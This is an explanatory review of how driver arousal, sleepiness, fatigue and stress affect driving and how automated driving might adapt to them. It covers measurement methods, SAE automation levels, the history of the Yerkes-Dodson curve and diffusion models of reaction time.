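# Driver Arousal, Fatigue and Emotion, and Whether Automated Driving Should Adapt to Them

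## Driver states, driving tasks and levels of automation

Driver state means the bodily and mental conditions that affect how well a person drives. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025) lists the five usual states: drowsiness, mental workload, distraction, emotion, and being under the influence of alcohol or drugs. Cars now estimate some of these with cameras and other sensors, and some cars adjust their warnings, braking or steering support in response.

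Suppose a nurse leaves the hospital at half past five in the morning after a night shift and drives home on an empty motorway. She has been awake since noon the day before. Her car can brake by itself and hold its lane, and a camera behind the steering wheel tracks her eyes. For forty minutes almost nothing happens. Then a lorry swings out in front of her and she brakes hard. For the next few minutes her heart pounds and she is furious at the other driver. Most of the field's terms apply to her at some point on this drive, and the states they describe do not rise and fall together.

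### The states

Arousal is how activated a person's body and brain are, from near sleep to extreme agitation. The nurse's arousal is low for forty minutes and then suddenly high. The relationship between arousal and performance is usually drawn as an inverted U. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, regardless of how activating it is. Fury and delight are both highly activating, while boredom and contentment are not. *Factors influencing emotional driving* (Shangguan, Han and colleagues, 2025) takes both terms from the psychologist James Russell's circumplex model, which places emotions on a plane with arousal and valence as its axes. Some versions add a third axis for how much control the person feels.

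Sleepiness, or drowsiness, is the physiological drive to fall asleep. Its strength depends mostly on time awake, past sleep and time of day. At least two of these make the nurse sleepier. She has been awake for more than seventeen hours, and she sets off at a time of day when sleepiness peaks. *The Effect of Partial Sleep Deprivation and Time-on-Task* places these peaks at roughly four to six in the morning and one to four in the afternoon. The boundary between waking and sleeping is also gradual. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, describe "local sleep", in which some regions of the brain drop briefly into sleep-like activity while the rest stays awake. A microsleep is the extreme case of local sleep.

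Fatigue is reduced capacity or willingness to continue a task. People also use the word for sleepiness, which causes confusion because a well-rested driver can still be fatigued after two hours of fog and roadworks. This is active fatigue, which comes from overload. Passive fatigue comes from monotony, when the driver has too little to do for too long, and an empty motorway is especially likely to cause it. Automated steering increases the likelihood further because watching a machine work is under-stimulating.

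Chong and Baldwin connect the two kinds of fatigue to an old dispute about why people get worse at keeping watch, which some researchers blamed on boredom and others on the exhaustion of mental resources. They think each side was describing a different kind of fatigue. But they are sceptical of "resources" as an explanation. The brain's energy use hardly changes between rest and hard mental work, so it is not obvious what runs out. They propose instead that hours of intense use strengthen the connections between nerve cells until the overworked regions need sleep-like pauses to reset. The distinction between active and passive fatigue does not depend on this hypothesis, but the hypothesis suggests why sleepiness and active fatigue can feel alike.

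Mental workload is how much of a person's attention and effort a task takes up at a given moment. As *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions* points out, sustained high workload leads to active fatigue and sustained low workload to passive fatigue. Workload can change within a second, whereas fatigue builds up over time. Whether workload is high or low matters when designing assistance, because automating the steering relieves an overloaded driver but removes one of the few things keeping an underloaded driver occupied.

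Acute stress is a short-lived bodily and mental response to a demand or threat, in this case the lorry. (Chong and Baldwin define fatigue itself as a state of stress, but they use the word much more broadly.) In the minute after she brakes, the nurse's arousal jumps, her emotional valence drops, and her workload spikes and falls back. Her need for sleep has not changed, because she has been awake just as long and it is still only ten past six. She will probably feel more awake for a while, and may really be more alert, but the sleepiness will return when the excitement wears off.

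A driver can be stressed and sleepy, fatigued but not sleepy, or highly aroused and happy. In *A Review of Psychophysiological Measures to Assess Cognitive States in Real-World Driving*, Lohani, Payne and Strayer (2019) treat a driver's overall arousal as the net result of workload, stress and drowsiness. Low workload, little stress and strong drowsiness together produce low arousal, while high workload and high stress without drowsiness produce over-arousal. Heart rate and skin conductance respond to all three, so a car cannot determine from a reading of high arousal whether the driver is angry, frightened or working hard at a difficult junction.

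### What driving consists of, and how researchers measure it

A van has stopped on the hard shoulder ahead with its door open. The nurse has to see it (noticing), realise that someone may step out (judging), choose whether to slow down or move over (deciding), and carry out the manoeuvre smoothly (controlling). This division simplifies real driving, but it is useful because a given state may impair one part and leave another intact, and because researchers use different instruments to study each part.

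The hazard perception test is the main instrument for measuring noticing and judging. Hazard perception means detecting and judging a developing danger on the road early enough to respond. Test-takers watch clips of real traffic, filmed from the driver's seat, and click as soon as a dangerous situation starts to develop. In the version that Mieran, Hill and colleagues (2025) used in *The effects of orally ingested Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol on drivers' hazard perception*, each test has thirty clips, test-takers must click on the road user who is about to cause the conflict, and the score is the average response time in seconds after some standardisation. Britain and Australia use similar tests for driving licences, according to *Effect of glaucoma on eye movement patterns and laboratory-based hazard detection ability*.

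Scoring drivers' responses to hazards takes judgement. In *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, Sun and Hua (2019) had three expert drivers mark a "hazard window" for every clip, from when the hazard first becomes detectable to when it is too late to avoid a collision. The windows lasted between 2 and 4.5 seconds. Sun and Hua measured response time from the start of the hazard. When a driver missed a hazard, they assigned a penalty time equal to the average for those who had responded plus three standard deviations.

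A late click is also ambiguous. The driver may have seen the hazard late, or she may have seen it in good time but not yet thought it dangerous enough to count. Sun and Hua call this second factor the driver's risk threshold, and they tried to measure it separately by replaying each clip and asking for a risk rating from 1 to 5. A sleepy driver and an angry one could get the same poor score for these two different reasons, and response time alone would not show which reason applied.

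Reaction time in the narrower sense is the delay between a clear signal, such as a tone or brake lights, and the driver's response. It excludes most of the time spent judging the situation. At 108 km/h a car covers 30 metres every second, so an extra half-second of delay means it travels another 15 metres before it starts braking.

Deciding is harder to observe, and researchers usually infer it from the safety margins a driver chooses. One margin is headway, the gap to the vehicle in front. Headway is more informative in seconds than in metres because it then shows how long the driver has to react. It is calculated by dividing the distance by the car's speed, so 60 metres at 108 km/h is two seconds. Another margin is the gap a driver accepts when pulling out into traffic. Mieran and colleagues used video tests of both. In the following-distance test, the viewer sees a car ahead and marks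 on a scale how much closer or further back she would drive, and the software converts the marks to seconds. In the gap test, she waits at the mouth of a side road while traffic passes, and clicks when she would go. The early gaps are short, and the final one lasts at least 6.83 seconds, which is long enough for nearly everybody. The score is the time from the start of the clip to the click, so it measures patience directly and the size of the accepted gap only indirectly.

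The usual measure of control is lane-position variability, the standard deviation of the car's sideways position in its lane. Researchers often abbreviate it as SDLP, for "standard deviation of lateral position", and informally call it weaving. If $x_i$ is the distance from the lane centre at the $i$-th of $n$ measurements, and $\bar{x}$ is the average, then

$$\mathrm{SDLP}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}.$$

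The standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP) measures how much a car's position in the lane varies and ignores any constant offset from the centre. A driver who stays 20 cm left of centre for the whole trip has an SDLP of zero. One who spends half the time 20 cm to the left and half 20 cm to the right has an SDLP of about 20 cm, although both drivers average 20 cm from the centre.

*Comparing the effects of oxazepam and diazepam in actual highway driving* describes the standard road test, which was developed in research on medicines. Participants drive about 100 km on a Dutch motorway in an hour, trying to hold 95 km/h and a steady position in the right-hand lane. An instructor with a second set of controls sits beside them. Equipment records the car's position four times a second, giving about 14,400 readings. Researchers remove the stretches where the driver was overtaking, so that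 deliberate lane changes don't count as poor steering, and use the remaining readings to calculate the standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP). When the car steers itself, SDLP measures the car's performance and provides almost no information about the driver.

### The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale

None of these measures shows the driver's state directly. For sleepiness, researchers most often ask drivers to rate their own on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). Torbjörn Åkerstedt, one of the scale's creators, recalls in *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)* (2024) that many rating scales have vague endpoints, so his group wanted a top step that everybody would recognise from experience, struggling to stay awake and failing. They built the rest of the scale below it.

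The first version of the scale had labels only on the odd numbers. *Auditive beta stimulation as a countermeasure against driver fatigue* reproduces the wording now common. Numbers below 5 are degrees of alertness, 5 is the neutral midpoint, 6 means some signs of sleepiness, 7 means sleepy but able to stay alert without effort, and 8 means that staying alert takes some effort.

Åkerstedt reads values above 7 as dangerous, 5 and 6 as a sort of "mushiness" typical of early shifts, and 3 or 4 as a normal day. Values of 1 or 2 are rare. *Methods for Assessment of Sleep and Circadian Rhythms in Cardiovascular Research* treats 7 itself as a sign of possible impairment. This difference matters whenever a study or a car maker uses a KSS cut-off to divide drivers into "alert" and "drowsy". The rating covers roughly the last ten minutes and describes a passing state rather than a general tendency to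 be sleepy. The setting also affects it, so the nurse might give herself an 8 at six o'clock and a 6 just after the lorry. Asking for a rating interrupts the driver, so a car cannot use the KSS as a continuous sensor. It has to estimate sleepiness from outward signs such as eyelid closure, and researchers often use the KSS to check those estimates.

### What the car does, and who is driving it

NHTSA's *Driver Assistance Technologies*, a consumer guide from the US road safety regulator, separates basic assistance functions that warn the driver from those that act on the car themselves. Forward collision warning alerts the driver when the car is closing on a vehicle ahead, but the driver must brake. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is imminent. It can add force if the driver is braking too weakly, or start braking if the driver has not reacted.

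Three types of lane support give the driver increasing help. A lane departure warning alerts the driver to a drift, lane keeping assistance steers gently back when the car is about to leave its lane, and lane centring steers continuously. Adaptive cruise control adjusts speed to keep a set distance from the vehicle in front.

These functions differ in whether they change the human's job. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a commonly used engineering standard, defines six levels of automation. It does not count emergency braking or lane keeping assistance as driving automation, because they intervene only briefly and leave the driver's task unchanged. NHTSA's guide, however, lists lane keeping assistance as an example of Level 1, so the labels are not applied consistently. Systems that steer or manage speed continuously do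 count under the SAE standard, and their level depends on what the human still has to do.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who must watch the road | Who must take over if the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human |
| 1 | Human and car share | Human | Human |
| 2 | Car | Human | Human |
| 3 (conditional automation) | Car | Car | Human, when asked |
| 4 | Car, within set limits | Car | Car |
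| 5 | Car, wherever a human could drive | Car | Car |

A level applies to the function in use, so one car can move between several levels in a single trip. With lane centring and adaptive cruise control both running, the nurse is at Level 2. At Levels 0 to 2 she is the driver, and everything the car does for her is called driver assistance. SAE International assigns the roles according to the system's design, so a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. If the nurse nods off at Level 2, the person responsible for watching the road is asleep, and the car may keep steering competently until it meets something it cannot handle.

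At Level 3 the human may stop watching, but must respond to a takeover request, the car's signal to resume driving within a given time. The car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. SAE International calls the necessary condition "receptivity" and compares it to being able to notice a telephone ringing without having watched it. The human must also react to obvious faults, such as a burst tyre, even without a request. A driver reading a book could meet these requirements, but it is hard to see how a sleeping driver could. SAE International therefore considers monitoring of the user most useful at Levels 2 and 3, since a Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop without human help.

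Level 3 is still rare. According to NHTSA, no car that consumers can buy in the United States has it. Halin and colleagues report that in Germany, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot became the first fully certified Level 3 system in 2022. It was certified for motorway driving at up to 60 km/h, and a 2025 version raised the limit to 95 km/h under certain conditions.

### Two uses for the same estimate

Suppose that at six o'clock, before the lorry appears, the nurse's car estimates from her eyes that she is dangerously sleepy. Should it change how it assists her? It could sound the collision warning earlier, brake sooner or correct a drift more firmly. This is state-conditioned assistance, meaning assistance whose timing, strength or availability depends on an estimate of the driver's state. In this form, it leaves the nurse in charge of the car.

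Another question is whether an estimate of the driver's state should change who controls the car. The car could slow down and stop against the driver's wishes, or a Level 3 car could keep driving instead of returning control to her. Some Level 2 cars already brake to a standstill when the driver stops showing that she is supervising. A missing response triggers that stop, whereas acting on an estimate of sleepiness would mean overruling a driver who is still responding.

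Halin and colleagues use "adaptive automation" to mean adjusting the level of automation to the driver's state and the surroundings. The term can blur the difference between warning the driver and changing what the car does. Whether to adapt should be decided separately for each, if only because mistakes have such different consequences. If a camera-based system wrongly classifies an alert driver as drowsy, an early warning annoys her for a second, but stopping the car on a motorway puts her in danger.

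## The inverted-U curve: where it came from and what it predicts

Driving researchers usually take their standard for a good driver state from the Yerkes-Dodson law, which in its popular form holds that people perform best at medium arousal and worse when they are drowsy or agitated. According to *Affective Automotive User Interfaces* (2020), a review of attempts to regulate drivers' emotions, most traffic researchers think people drive best at medium arousal and medium to high valence (pleasantness). These two goals can conflict because pleasant emotions tend to raise arousal too. Cheering up a driver who is already at the best level of arousal could make her drive worse.

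The experiment behind the law involved no people and no measurement of arousal.

### Mice, shocks and two boxes

Yerkes and Dodson (1908), in *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, trained forty mice to choose a white box over a black one. A mouse that entered the white box could walk through it to the nest. If it started into the black box, the experimenter gave it a shock through the floor. He swapped the boxes' colours at least every four tests, so a mouse could not succeed by always going left.

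Each mouse had ten tests every morning until it made no mistakes for three days in a row. Its score was the number of tests it had before those three days, so a low score meant fast learning.

Yerkes and Dodson expected stronger shocks to speed up learning until they became injurious, but their first set of mice learned fastest with the medium shock. Mice that received the strong shock learned more slowly, and only one in four of those that received the weak shock had learned the task after twenty days. For the second set, they made the boxes much easier to tell apart, mainly to save time, and this time the strongest shock produced the fastest learning. They suspected that the difficulty of the discrimination explained the contradiction, so they tested a third set of mice with boxes that differed only slightly in brightness.

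| Telling the boxes apart | Mice per shock strength | Shock strengths, in the experimenters' own units | Strength with the fastest learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | Five, from 135 to 420 | 420 |
| Medium | 4 | Roughly 125, 300 and 500 | Roughly 300 |
| Hard | 2 | Four, starting at 135 | 195 |

They concluded from the last column that the easier the discrimination, the stronger the most effective shock. But each condition had only two or four mice, and the easy series stopped at 420 units while the medium one went up to about 500. Mice in the easy condition might also have slowed down at 500. Yerkes and Dodson acknowledged that they had not found the limits of the effect. They also noticed that mice facing strong shocks chose just as quickly as the others, but less carefully.

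### How shock strength became arousal

For decades psychologists used "the Yerkes-Dodson law" to mean this finding about difficulty. *Yerkes-Dodson* (Teigen, 1994) traces how the law's meaning changed from 1908 onwards, and *Arousal and performance* (Nieuwenhuis, 2024) dates the main change to the 1950s. Psychologists then focused on the two U-shaped lines in the original graph and forgot the straight one from the easy condition. They also relabelled the axes, changing shock strength to motivation or drive, and speed of learning to performance in general. Meanwhile physiologists were describing the ascending reticular activating system, a network that regulates how activated the brain is, and over the following years arousal replaced drive on the horizontal axis.

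The psychologist Donald Hebb was the first to propose an inverted-U relationship between arousal and performance, in 1955. Nieuwenhuis therefore thinks "Hebb's curve" would be a better name. He also mentions a re-analysis of the 1908 data in which the curve for the hard condition became a straight line when the analyst defined learning speed differently.

The new labels changed the claim considerably. A shock punishes a particular wrong choice, whereas arousal is a state that someone brings to the task. A very strong shock might slow learning just by making a mouse afraid of both boxes. The mice were also acquiring a habit over days or weeks, while most drivers are using a skill they learned years ago. Hebb may still be right, but his curve needs its own evidence.

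### Why high arousal might hurt

People who are nearly asleep perform badly for fairly obvious reasons, but the drop in performance at high arousal needs more explaining. The best-known explanation is J. A. Easterbrook's 1959 proposal that people use fewer cues from their surroundings as arousal rises.

Suppose a driver is turning across traffic at a busy junction. She needs to keep track of the oncoming cars, the traffic light, the pedestrians in the side road and a cyclist coming up beside her. At low arousal she also takes in a billboard and the conversation on the radio. As her arousal rises, she first stops noticing the billboard and the radio, and her driving improves. If it keeps rising once she has shut out everything irrelevant, she starts to miss things she needs to track, such as the cyclist.

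This also explains why the best level of arousal should be lower for harder tasks, as it was in the mouse data. Following an empty motorway lane requires only a few cues, so a driver can become quite aroused before she misses one she needs. A junction requires many, so she starts missing them at a lower level of arousal.

Easterbrook's account is more specific than the curve because it predicts which things go wrong. An agitated driver might brake promptly for the car in front but miss the cyclist, and a single performance score would average the two. Nieuwenhuis points out that narrowed attention can also help people concentrate on the most urgent information and act fast in an emergency, even though it lowers their scores in a typical laboratory test.

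Adaptive gain theory, which Nieuwenhuis also discusses, instead holds that sustained high arousal weakens a person's focus on the current task and makes her explore alternatives, which would help her escape from a stressful situation. *Pupillary dynamics during hands-off L2 driving and transitions of control* describes excessive arousal as both narrowing attention and making people more distractible, a combination it calls paradoxical. In a car, a driver whose attention has narrowed might miss a warning light at the edge of the dashboard, but the same light might pull a distractible driver's eyes off the road.

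### Testing the curve with pupils

The law appears in many textbooks, but few researchers had checked its shape in people. *A disinhibitory circuit mechanism explains a general principle of peak performance* (Beerendonk, Mejías and colleagues, 2024) calls the human evidence "mixed at best". One reason is that people in ordinary laboratory experiments rarely become extremely drowsy or agitated, and researchers who sample only the middle of a curve can easily mistake it for a straight line.

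Beerendonk and her colleagues dealt with this by collecting about 3,500 trials from each participant over several hours. The six tasks required people to detect or tell apart sights or sounds against background noise. The researchers adjusted the difficulty until participants were right 75% of the time, and used pupil size just before each trial as their index of arousal. Pupils widen and narrow slightly from moment to moment even when nothing in the room changes.

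They scored the answers with a measure called d-prime, which separates the ability to detect a signal from the habit of saying yes. If $H$ is the share of signals a person reports, $F$ is the share of empty trials on which she reports a signal anyway, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F).$$

Someone who catches 75% of the signals and raises a false alarm on 25% of the empty trials has a d-prime of about 1.35. Saying yes every time would catch all the signals but show no ability to tell them from noise.

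When the researchers sorted the trials into twenty equal groups by pupil size, d-prime was highest in the middle groups. A curve with a peak fitted the data better than a straight line for both detection and discrimination, whether people were responding to sights or sounds. Responses were also fastest at intermediate pupil sizes. The pattern largely remained after the researchers statistically removed the effect of time spent on the tasks, so it was not just a result of people tiring during the session. The better fit shows that the relationship is curved, but a curve can fit better even when performance drops only slightly at either end. This method also cannot show how much worse a very drowsy or very agitated person would do if nobody reached those states during the session.

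In a University of Amsterdam statement (2024), Beerendonk says the work consolidates the law "as a fundamental principle in human decision-making". This refers to Hebb's version of the law.

Research on mice has produced similar curves, but their shape can depend on how arousal is measured. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports an inverted U between pupil diameter and the chance that a mouse was in its best-performing state. When the researchers used facial movement alone as the index, performance rose with it, but combining facial movement with running speed restored the inverted U. Facial movement picks up differences at the calm end and running speed picks up those at the energetic end, so an index built on only one of them can miss half the curve. A car's sensors could also miss part of it.

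Beerendonk and her colleagues also built a computer model of how the curve might arise. At its core, two populations of nerve cells accumulate evidence for competing answers, such as "there was a tone" and "there was no tone". Each suppresses the other through a shared group of inhibitory cells until one dominates. The researchers added two more groups of inhibitory cells, named after the molecules they produce. SST cells suppress both accumulating populations, and VIP cells reduce that suppression by inhibiting the SST cells. Arousal excites both the SST and the VIP cells.

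When arousal is low, the SST cells slightly suppress the accumulators, which respond weakly to what the person sees or hears. As arousal rises, the VIP cells fire more and inhibit the SST cells, so the accumulators become more sensitive. Performance peaks when the VIP cells reach their maximum firing rate. Beyond that point, further arousal still drives the SST cells, which overcome the VIP cells' inhibition and suppress the accumulators again.

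The model shows that a fairly simple circuit could produce the curve, but not that people's brains contain that circuit. Nieuwenhuis says that testing some of its assumptions will require invasive recordings in animals. A conference abstract, *Baseline Activity of V1 Interneurons Connects Pupil-Linked Arousal to Engaged Behavioral State*, offers some indirect support. The resting activity of inhibitory cells in the visual cortex helped to account statistically for an inverted U between arousal and engagement, while the activity of the main excitatory cells did not. However, the inhibitory cells were fast-spiking, a type researchers usually distinguish from SST and VIP cells, so the result supports a role for inhibition in general, not this particular wiring.

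Nieuwenhuis has three other reservations about the model. It places the best level of arousal at the same point for every task, although earlier experiments found that the best level is higher for easier tasks. It handles only simple choices, and it treats high arousal purely as a fault, without explaining what function it might serve. The first two reservations matter most for driving, which involves tasks of varying difficulty, nearly all of them more complicated than detecting a tone.

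### The curve as a formula

A simple version of the curve is

$$\text{performance}=P-k(a-a^*)^2.$$

Here $a$ is the person's arousal, $a^*$ is the best level for the task, $P$ is how well the person performs at arousal $a$, and $k$ sets how steeply performance falls on either side of $a^*$. The parabola is only a convenient choice. *A Multiple-Well Framework for Human Perceptual Decision-Making* notes that researchers disagree about the exact shape but broadly agree that there is some intermediate "working range". A simulation in *How light reshapes the mind*, on indoor lighting and concentration, uses a curve that is flat in the middle and falls more steeply when arousal is too high than when it is too low. The paper says that the shape comes from the literature and the numbers were chosen for illustration. If the real curve has a wide flat top, most drivers' arousal needs no adjusting most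 of the time.

Suppose arousal runs from 0 to 10, with $P=100$, $k=2$ and $a^*=5$. If a car detects that its driver's performance has dropped to 82, then $(a-5)^2=9$, so her arousal is either 2 or 8. From that score alone, the car can't tell whether she is the nurse at six in the morning, half asleep on an empty motorway, or the nurse a few minutes later, furious at the lorry driver.

The car might then raise her arousal by 2 points, for example by playing a loud tone. If she was at 2, she moves to 4 and her score rises from 82 to 98. If she was at 8, she moves to 10 and her score falls from 82 to 50. The loss is twice the gain, 32 points against 16, because the curve gets steeper further from the peak. The car would therefore have to guess correctly which side of the peak she is on two-thirds of the time to break even.

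More generally, if she is a distance $d$ from the best level and the car shifts her arousal by $\delta$, the probability that it has chosen the right direction must exceed

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\delta}{4d}.$$

A shift of half a point would break even at about 54%. So on this model, a gentle intervention needs only slightly better than a coin toss, while a strong one needs real confidence about which side of the peak the driver is on. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that errors in the two directions cost the same apart from the shape of the curve.)

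This ambiguity arises in real data. A common test of drivers' mental state is the detection response task, in which drivers press a small switch whenever they feel a vibration, which comes every three to five seconds. Slow responses suggest a problem. *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment* (Biondi, 2024) reports that when several teams used the task during partly automated driving, responses slowed. Biondi and his coauthors took this as a sign of underload, since the car was doing most of the driving, while others took it as a sign of overload, since supervising a machine is extra work. Both interpretations fit the curve, and researchers could not tell from response times alone which was right.

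He advises collecting evidence that could separate the two, such as self-reports or brain recordings. One team did this and found more alpha activity, which suggests drowsiness because this brain rhythm usually accompanies relaxation. In the nurse's case, the time of day and the length of her shift would already give the car a lot of information.

### Drivers from drowsy to stressed

Omnicuris, a medical education site, summarises a recent study that comes closest to testing the whole curve in driving. The researchers placed drivers' states on a single arousal scale, from extreme drowsiness to acute stress, and compared steering and responses on highways and urban roads.

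Several results fit the inverted U. Drowsy drivers kept their lane position less well on highways and responded more slowly. On urban roads, where arousal was presumably higher, heavy mental load and acute stress made lane keeping worse. Giving drivers an arousing extra task on a long highway stretch improved their lane keeping, as expected if their arousal was below the best level beforehand.

But the same extra task led to more speeding and to worse responses overall. If low arousal was the drivers' only problem, raising it should have helped their responses as well as their steering. The two measures may have different optimum levels of arousal, so that the task brought drivers closer to one and past the other. A simpler explanation, which I find at least as plausible on these results, is that an extra task wakes people up but also takes some of their attention away from the road. The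 formula includes only the first effect.

Lane keeping is an awkward measure for testing the curve because it does not reliably get worse at high arousal. Drowsiness worsens lane keeping, while a mental task such as a phone conversation improves it, and Markkula and Engström (2017), in *Simulating effects of arousal on lane keeping*, ask whether the two states are opposite ends of one spectrum. If they are, lane keeping keeps improving across that range instead of peaking and then declining. Pavlidis, Dcosta and colleagues (2016), in *Dissecting Driver Behaviors Under Cognitive, Emotional, Sensorimotor, and Mixed Stressors*, raised the arousal of 59 drivers in a simulator in several ways, and those under mental or emotional stress often strayed less from their lane than before. A field study, *Understanding the Interactions Between Driving Behavior and Well-being in Daily Driving*, links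 higher arousal to better driving, so everyday driving may fall mostly on the rising side of the curve.

A single scale also works poorly for a driver who is in two states at once. After the lorry, the nurse is both very sleepy and very angry. If the two cancel out in the net arousal that Lohani and colleagues describe, she is at about 5 and the formula gives her a perfect score, even though few people would consider her safe to drive.

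### Whether a movable optimum can be wrong

The optimum $a^*$ depends on the task, which invites the objection that an inverted U can fit any result. Suppose researchers compare drivers at two levels of arousal. If the more aroused drivers do better, the optimum must lie above the midpoint between the two levels. If they do worse, it lies below the midpoint, and if there is no difference, it lies at the midpoint.

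Three levels are too few to test the parabola itself. The formula has three adjustable numbers, so it can exactly fit any three points that rise and then fall, however high or low they are. A test needs at least four levels, and the original mouse experiment used only three in its first set. The 2024 study was a much stricter test because it had twenty pupil-size groups, most of which could have fallen off the curve.

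The best reply to the objection is to predict where the optimum should be before looking at the results. Hebb's curve alone does not provide such a prediction, but the older finding that harder tasks have a lower optimum does. That claim would be false if people needed more arousal for hard tasks than for easy ones. Yerkes and Dodson tested it in roughly this way when they guessed that difficulty explained their contradictory results and ran a third set of mice to check.

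Sörensen and colleagues (2022) describe a possible mechanism for the curve in *Arousal state affects perceptual decision-making by modulating hierarchical sensory processing*. They added a single control to an artificial neural network for vision, which turned the responses of the whole network up or down as a stand-in for arousal. Performance peaked at a high setting on easy tasks and at a medium setting on hard ones. This shift in the optimum followed from how the setting affected successive layers of the network, without anyone adjusting it by hand for each task.

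A later drug experiment makes the reply harder to apply. *Adaptive arousal regulation* (Beerendonk, Mejías and colleagues, 2025) found that atomoxetine, which acts on noradrenaline and dopamine, raised people's overall arousal and shifted the entire curve with it. Donepezil, which acts on a different chemical system, had no measurable effect on either. The paper concludes that performance depends on arousal relative to a person's current overall state. If so, the optimum depends on the person's condition as well as the task, and a car could not use one fixed pupil size as its limit for "too aroused". The height of the peak is also separate from its position, so a sleep-deprived driver may still drive badly at her best level of arousal for that night, which in the formula means a lower $P$.

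For driving, the reply works only if researchers can rank tasks by difficulty in advance, which is not straightforward. An empty motorway is easy to steer along but hard to stay alert on, so one could argue for either a high or a low optimal level of arousal. The study that Omnicuris describes is consistent with the reply, since extra arousal helped lane keeping on the highway and hurt it in town, but this is stronger evidence if the researchers predicted it than if they noticed it afterwards. In a fair test, researchers would rank several stretches of road by difficulty beforehand, test the same drivers on each at four or more levels of arousal, and score steering and hazard responses separately. Without such results, the curve gives designers good reason to find out which side of the peak a driver is on, but they cannot use it to calculate how much arousal to add or remove.

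## How sleepiness and fatigue change perception and control

The nurse's arousal is low on the empty motorway because she has been awake for so long, the hour is early and the road is monotonous. Only sleep can reverse the effect of being awake so long. The effect of the early hour will fade by itself later in the morning as her body clock raises her arousal, and a more varied road would relieve the monotony at once.

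### Time awake, the body clock and time on task

The need for sleep grows with every hour awake, and sleep reduces it. The body clock runs on a cycle of about 24 hours whether or not the person sleeps. During the day it promotes wakefulness strongly enough to offset most of the growing need for sleep, so people don't usually get steadily drowsier as the day goes on. This support fades in the early hours of the morning, when the need for sleep is greatest.

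One long sleep can temporarily hide the effects of weeks of short nights. After ten hours in bed, a person who has slept too little for weeks performs normally for the first few hours awake, then gets worse much faster than a well-rested person, especially at night. If the nurse has slept badly all month, she could start her shift feeling fine and still be in a worse state by dawn than we would expect from seventeen hours awake alone.

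Time on task slows reactions within minutes, even in rested people. The standard measure is the psychomotor vigilance test, in which a person watches a screen and presses a button whenever a counter starts, at unpredictable intervals of a few seconds. In *Dopaminergic Polymorphisms Associated with Time-on-Task Declines and Fatigue*, 332 young adults took a 20-minute version. On average, their reactions were 14.2% slower in the last four minutes than in the first four, but individual results varied widely. One person's reaction times doubled, while another's improved by 13%.

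An hour of dull driving has a similar effect on how people feel, but less effect on how they steer. Ma, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between Drivers’ Cognitive Fatigue and Speed Variability*, had 21 professional drivers follow a simulated car at 70 km/h for an hour, starting at 9 a.m. after a full night's sleep. The drivers reported more fatigue afterwards on all five parts of a questionnaire, and their pupils shrank during the drive. Their lane-position variability did not measurably change. Drivers who varied their speed more felt less sleepy, and Ma and colleagues think varying speed more, within the limit, may help keep a driver alert. Alertness could also be what leads drivers to vary their speed. If varying speed does help, drivers lose that benefit when adaptive cruise control manages their speed.

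### Why the slowest responses slow down most

Sleep loss does more to a person's worst reactions than to the average one. In *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences*, 18 people took the vigilance test rested and after a night without sleep. Their median reaction time rose from 243 to 301 milliseconds, an increase of about a quarter. Their lapses, which in this test usually means responses slower than half a second, went from 0.56 to 7.67 per person, nearly fourteen times as many. (The same sleepless night did not slow their choices between gambles, so sleep loss doesn't slow everything equally.)

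The best-developed account of this pattern comes from Ratcliff and Van Dongen, in *Diffusion model for one-choice reaction-time tasks*. In their model, evidence that a signal has appeared builds up from moment to moment, with random noise, until there is enough to trigger a response. If $x(t)$ is the evidence after $t$ seconds, then

$$x(t)=vt+sW(t),$$

where $v$ is the drift rate, the average speed at which evidence builds up, and $sW(t)$ is the noise. (Drift here has nothing to do with the car drifting in its lane.) The person responds when $x$ reaches a boundary $a$. The full reaction time also includes a "nondecision" part for taking in the signal and moving the hand or foot.

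For a fixed drift rate, the time taken to reach the boundary has

$$\text{mean}=\frac{a}{v},\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\frac{s\sqrt{a}}{v^{3/2}}.$$

If the drift rate halves, decision time doubles on average and its standard deviation grows by a factor of about 2.8. The nondecision part of reaction time doesn't change, so average reaction time less than doubles, but its standard deviation still nearly triples.

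The drift rate also varies from one signal to the next, which stretches the slow tail further. The table leaves out the noise and uses invented numbers: a boundary of 100 units, a nondecision time of 150 milliseconds, and a drop of 400 units per second in every drift rate after a night without sleep.

| Signal | Drift rate, rested | Reaction time, rested | Drift rate, sleepless | Reaction time, sleepless | Slowing |
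|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1,300 | 227 ms | 900 | 261 ms | 34 ms |
| Typical | 1,000 | 250 ms | 600 | 317 ms | 67 ms |
| Slow | 700 | 293 ms | 300 | 483 ms | 190 ms |

The same loss of drift delays the slow response by more than five times as much as the fast one, because decision time depends on one divided by the drift rate. A signal that had a drift rate of only 400 in the rested person now has a drift rate of zero. Only noise can then move the evidence to the boundary, which may take seconds, and this appears in the test as a lapse.

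In *Modeling Simple Driving Tasks with a One-Boundary Diffusion Model*, Ratcliff and Strayer explain why the model must let drift rate vary between signals. With a fixed drift rate, the chance of responding in the next instant, given no response so far, rises and then stays high. In sleep-deprived people, this chance falls to a low level as the wait grows longer, because the signals still unanswered are mostly those with very low drift rates.

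The model fits the reaction times of sleep-deprived people well, and the drift rates that Ratcliff and Van Dongen estimated from it matched separate predictions of how alert people should be. But reaction times alone determine only the ratios between the drift rate, its variability and the height of the boundary, not their individual values. "Slower evidence gathering" therefore partly means that evidence gathering is slow relative to its variability.

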